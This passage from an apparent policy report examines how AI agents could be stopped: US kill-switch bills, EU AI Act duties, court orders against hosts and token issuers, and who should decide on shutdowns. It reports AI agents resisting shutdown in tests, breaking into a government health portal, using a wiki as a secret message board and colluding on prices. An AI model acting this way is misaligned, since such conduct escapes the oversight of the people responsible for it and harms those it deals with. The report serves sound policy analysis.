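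The 80% figure may be too high. Journalists are less likely to report a harm that somebody stopped early, and an article written on the day of the harm won't mention a stop a month later. The figure also includes cases where somebody could have stopped the system but didn't, so it isn't the share of systems that were impossible to stop. Silent collusion would rarely appear in the database, because buyers don't know about it.

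### Three American bills

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to restrict or shut down their AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department could change both definitions by rule.

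These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

The department could issue an order only after a "covered incident", in which a system has interfered with a shutdown, hidden its actions from a monitor, pursued a goal that nobody intended, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage by unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out. Officials would get no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking the department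 wouldn't suspend the order.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order, and up to $2 million for other violations. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be ruinous. A company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might decide to stay online for a while and pay the fine.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The July attack on Hugging Face grew out of a security test, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. The government could have replied that agents loose on the internet are no longer in a test.

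A pricing cartel might also qualify in principle. If agents overcharged buyers by $3 an item without their owners intending it, the damage would reach $100 million after about 33 million sales. But somebody would first have to detect the cartel and add up the losses.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the US and let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul blocked the request by objecting, as reported in News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The Senate can still take up the bill in other ways.

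The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, wouldn't give anyone the power to order a stop. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and guidelines for finding, identifying, monitoring and controlling agents on an organisation's network. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer says the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". This greatly overstates what guidelines can do unless another law makes them compulsory.

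A fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban systems capable of subverting shutdown commands, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*. Read literally, the ban might cover several models already on sale, since some have interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests.

None of these bills had become law by early October. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in mid-September that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections.

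### Powers that already exist

The US government has already caused an abrupt stop without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government pointed to a method of bypassing the safeguards but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass.

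The EU's AI Act is more explicit. People must be able to halt a high-risk system safely with a stop button or something similar, and a business that has reason to think its system is dangerous must suspend it. National authorities can order companies to withdraw such a system. But the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, and high-risk uses include credit scoring but not ordinary shop pricing or share trading. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that refuses. Perez objects that the Act requires a stop button without saying who may press it, on what evidence, or when the system may restart.

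Authorities also can't act on incidents they don't know about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository. The company hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Uncertainty about when the law requires a report may be part of the reason.

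Few rules elsewhere are binding. California's executive order of 18 September provides for an expert panel, but a governor can't use an executive order to give officials power over private companies without a basis in law. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidance in August, but it only advises and can't order a company to switch anything off. Perez examined forty sets of AI rules from the US, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of them fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to restart.

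### An agent without an operator

Most of these laws depend on an agent having a developer or user who can obey an order. Suppose the person who deployed the $300,000 trading agent from the previous section has died. Homeland Security could order its model's supplier to cut off the account, if that company is large enough, but the agent would switch to a downloadable model, and nobody can remotely shut down a copy that runs on somebody else's machine.

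| Law or bill | Who could order a stop | Would it reach the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Only while the agent rents a covered model |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The model's developer | Only while the developer runs the model |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody | Organisations could lock it out of their own networks |
| EU AI Act | National authorities or the Commission | Mainly through the model's provider |
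| Court order against hosts and token issuers | A judge | Yes, where the court can find them and bind them |

Courts already have experience ordering harmful software stopped. In 2010, Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants over Waledac, a network of hijacked computers, and a US court ordered the web addresses that controlled it cut off. In 2011, another court let the Justice Department take over the servers behind a similar network, Coreflood, and send the infected computers a command to stop the malicious program. Both orders applied to the infrastructure, so neither court needed the operators to come forward.

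A court could similarly order a host to switch off an agent, or a stablecoin issuer to freeze the agent's money. But somebody has to find the host first, and as the Tornado Cash case showed, the authorities may have no power over a program that nobody owns. Perez proposes a public emergency power over infrastructure companies, which could work faster than a lawsuit. Of the proposals here, this would be the most effective against an agent without an operator. It would also be the easiest to misuse, because hosts and token issuers serve millions of people who have nothing to do with the agent.

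### Who should decide?

The right decision depends on how likely the fault is and on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a real fault does $9 million of harm an hour, and stopping a healthy system costs $1 million an hour. If p is the probability that the fault is real, stopping is worthwhile when

p × 9 > (1 − p) × 1, which means p > 0.10.

A company that loses the full $1 million but pays for only a tenth of the harm would not stop the system until p was above 0.53. A regulator that takes the blame for disasters but counts only a tenth of the lost business would stop it as soon as p was above about 0.01. Between those two values, they would make opposite decisions even if they agreed on all the facts.

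The best argument for leaving the switch with the company is that its engineers know what a strange log entry means and which customers depend on the system, and they can act in seconds. But OpenAI's staff had these advantages in June and advised that the test could continue. Kennedy's bill would have made no difference in that case, because the company already had a switch.

A regulator doesn't lose revenue when a system stops, but it can have other reasons to hesitate. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European regulator did so on 12 March. The US regulator, which had certified the design, was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground it, on 13 March. Officials can also order a stop too quickly, or use one to punish a company they dislike. The June order against Anthropic may have been justified, but outsiders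 couldn't check, because the government never published the order or stated its legal basis.

Courts are more independent but usually too slow to make the initial decision to order a stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then replaced it with another that had the same effect. Despite the ruling, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

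Exchanges and online marketplaces can halt trading without knowing whose agent is at fault, but only on their own platforms. A marketplace that sells its own goods also has a reason to abuse this power by calling a rival's shopping agent dangerous. The law on keeping out unwanted software is unsettled. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages, lasted more than five years and ended in a settlement that barred hiQ from doing so.

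Automatic rules are the fastest option and have no revenue to protect. They work well when trouble builds up in measurable steps. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of agents' violations, on average almost four steps in advance. But a rule can't distinguish a fault from an unusual day that its designers didn't foresee, and whoever sets the threshold decides for everyone, in advance, when a stop will happen.

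Stopping a system at the wrong time can kill people as well as lose money. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its engine, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes. As the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Stopping an agent halfway through a trade is far less dangerous, but it may still leave the agent's owner unable to sell shares or pay a debt on time.

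Agents may also obey the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A competitor could use the same trick to remove a rival's pricing agent from the market. Anyone with a right to stop an agent therefore needs a reliable way to prove that right.

Who can order a stop should depend on how long it lasts. A pause of a few minutes usually does little harm, so weak evidence is enough, and automatic rules, market operators and junior staff should all be able to start one. A shutdown of several days should require an order from a company or regulator that can explain its reasons, and a longer one should require a court order. Other industries already do something like this. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown for safety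 reasons, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an emergency order lasting up to sixty days when going to court first isn't practicable.

The AI Kill Switch Act has no such time limit. It also doesn't specify what a company must prove before it may restart, whereas each Boeing 737 MAX could fly again only after receiving every correction the US regulator required. Only the company may appeal, so a thousand shops whose agents stopped working would depend on their supplier to do so.

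### A universal switch and a local one

Some critics think that a kill switch is unworkable or would make things worse. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that the switch would itself cause a disaster. This worry has some precedent. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that attackers had built to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. A switch that could turn off every AI system in a country would be an even more attractive target.

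These are good reasons not to build one switch for everything, and agents' ability to change models and hosts is another. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, though, each company would control its own switch, and any company that runs a hosted model can already cut off its customers. The security objection still applies on a smaller scale, since a hacker who got into one large provider's controls could stop thousands of businesses at once.

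A local switch is worth having because most faulty agents probably won't try to escape it. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which models resisted shutdown in about 16% of cases, far less than in experiments designed to provoke them. That is still high for software that handles money, but Perez points out that revoking the harness's password or payment permission works whether or not the model cooperates. This would stop an ordinary shop's pricing agent. An agent that holds its own keys is a separate and much smaller problem.

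### When the agent is in another country

Courts disagree about whether they can issue worldwide orders. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove certain search results everywhere. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice declined to require Google to remove links worldwide under European privacy law. A court that ordered a foreign host to switch off an agent could face the same dispute, and the agent might have moved to another host before the judges settled it.

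A country harmed by AI agents may not have the power to stop them. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI's agents broke into a non-public Australian government health portal and used a German wiki as a secret message board. Australia could disconnect its portal, but the agents were running on an American company's machines. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the US government could order that company to act, and the bill gives foreign governments no way to request an order.

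The opposite problem arises when one country's order stops a service everywhere, as happened in June. A shop in Lisbon whose agent relied on Fable 5 lost its model because of an American security decision that the shop had no part in. The shop could have switched to another supplier's model, but the pricing experiments showed that a different model may set very different prices.

Countries can sometimes stop something together without a treaty. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX across most of the world within days, each acting only for its own airspace and airlines. They could do the same with an agent by ordering the hosts, exchanges and token issuers in their own territory to refuse it. But an agent would be harder to stop than an aircraft, which has to land somewhere and whose location regulators know. The agent could keep running as long as a host in one country accepted its money.
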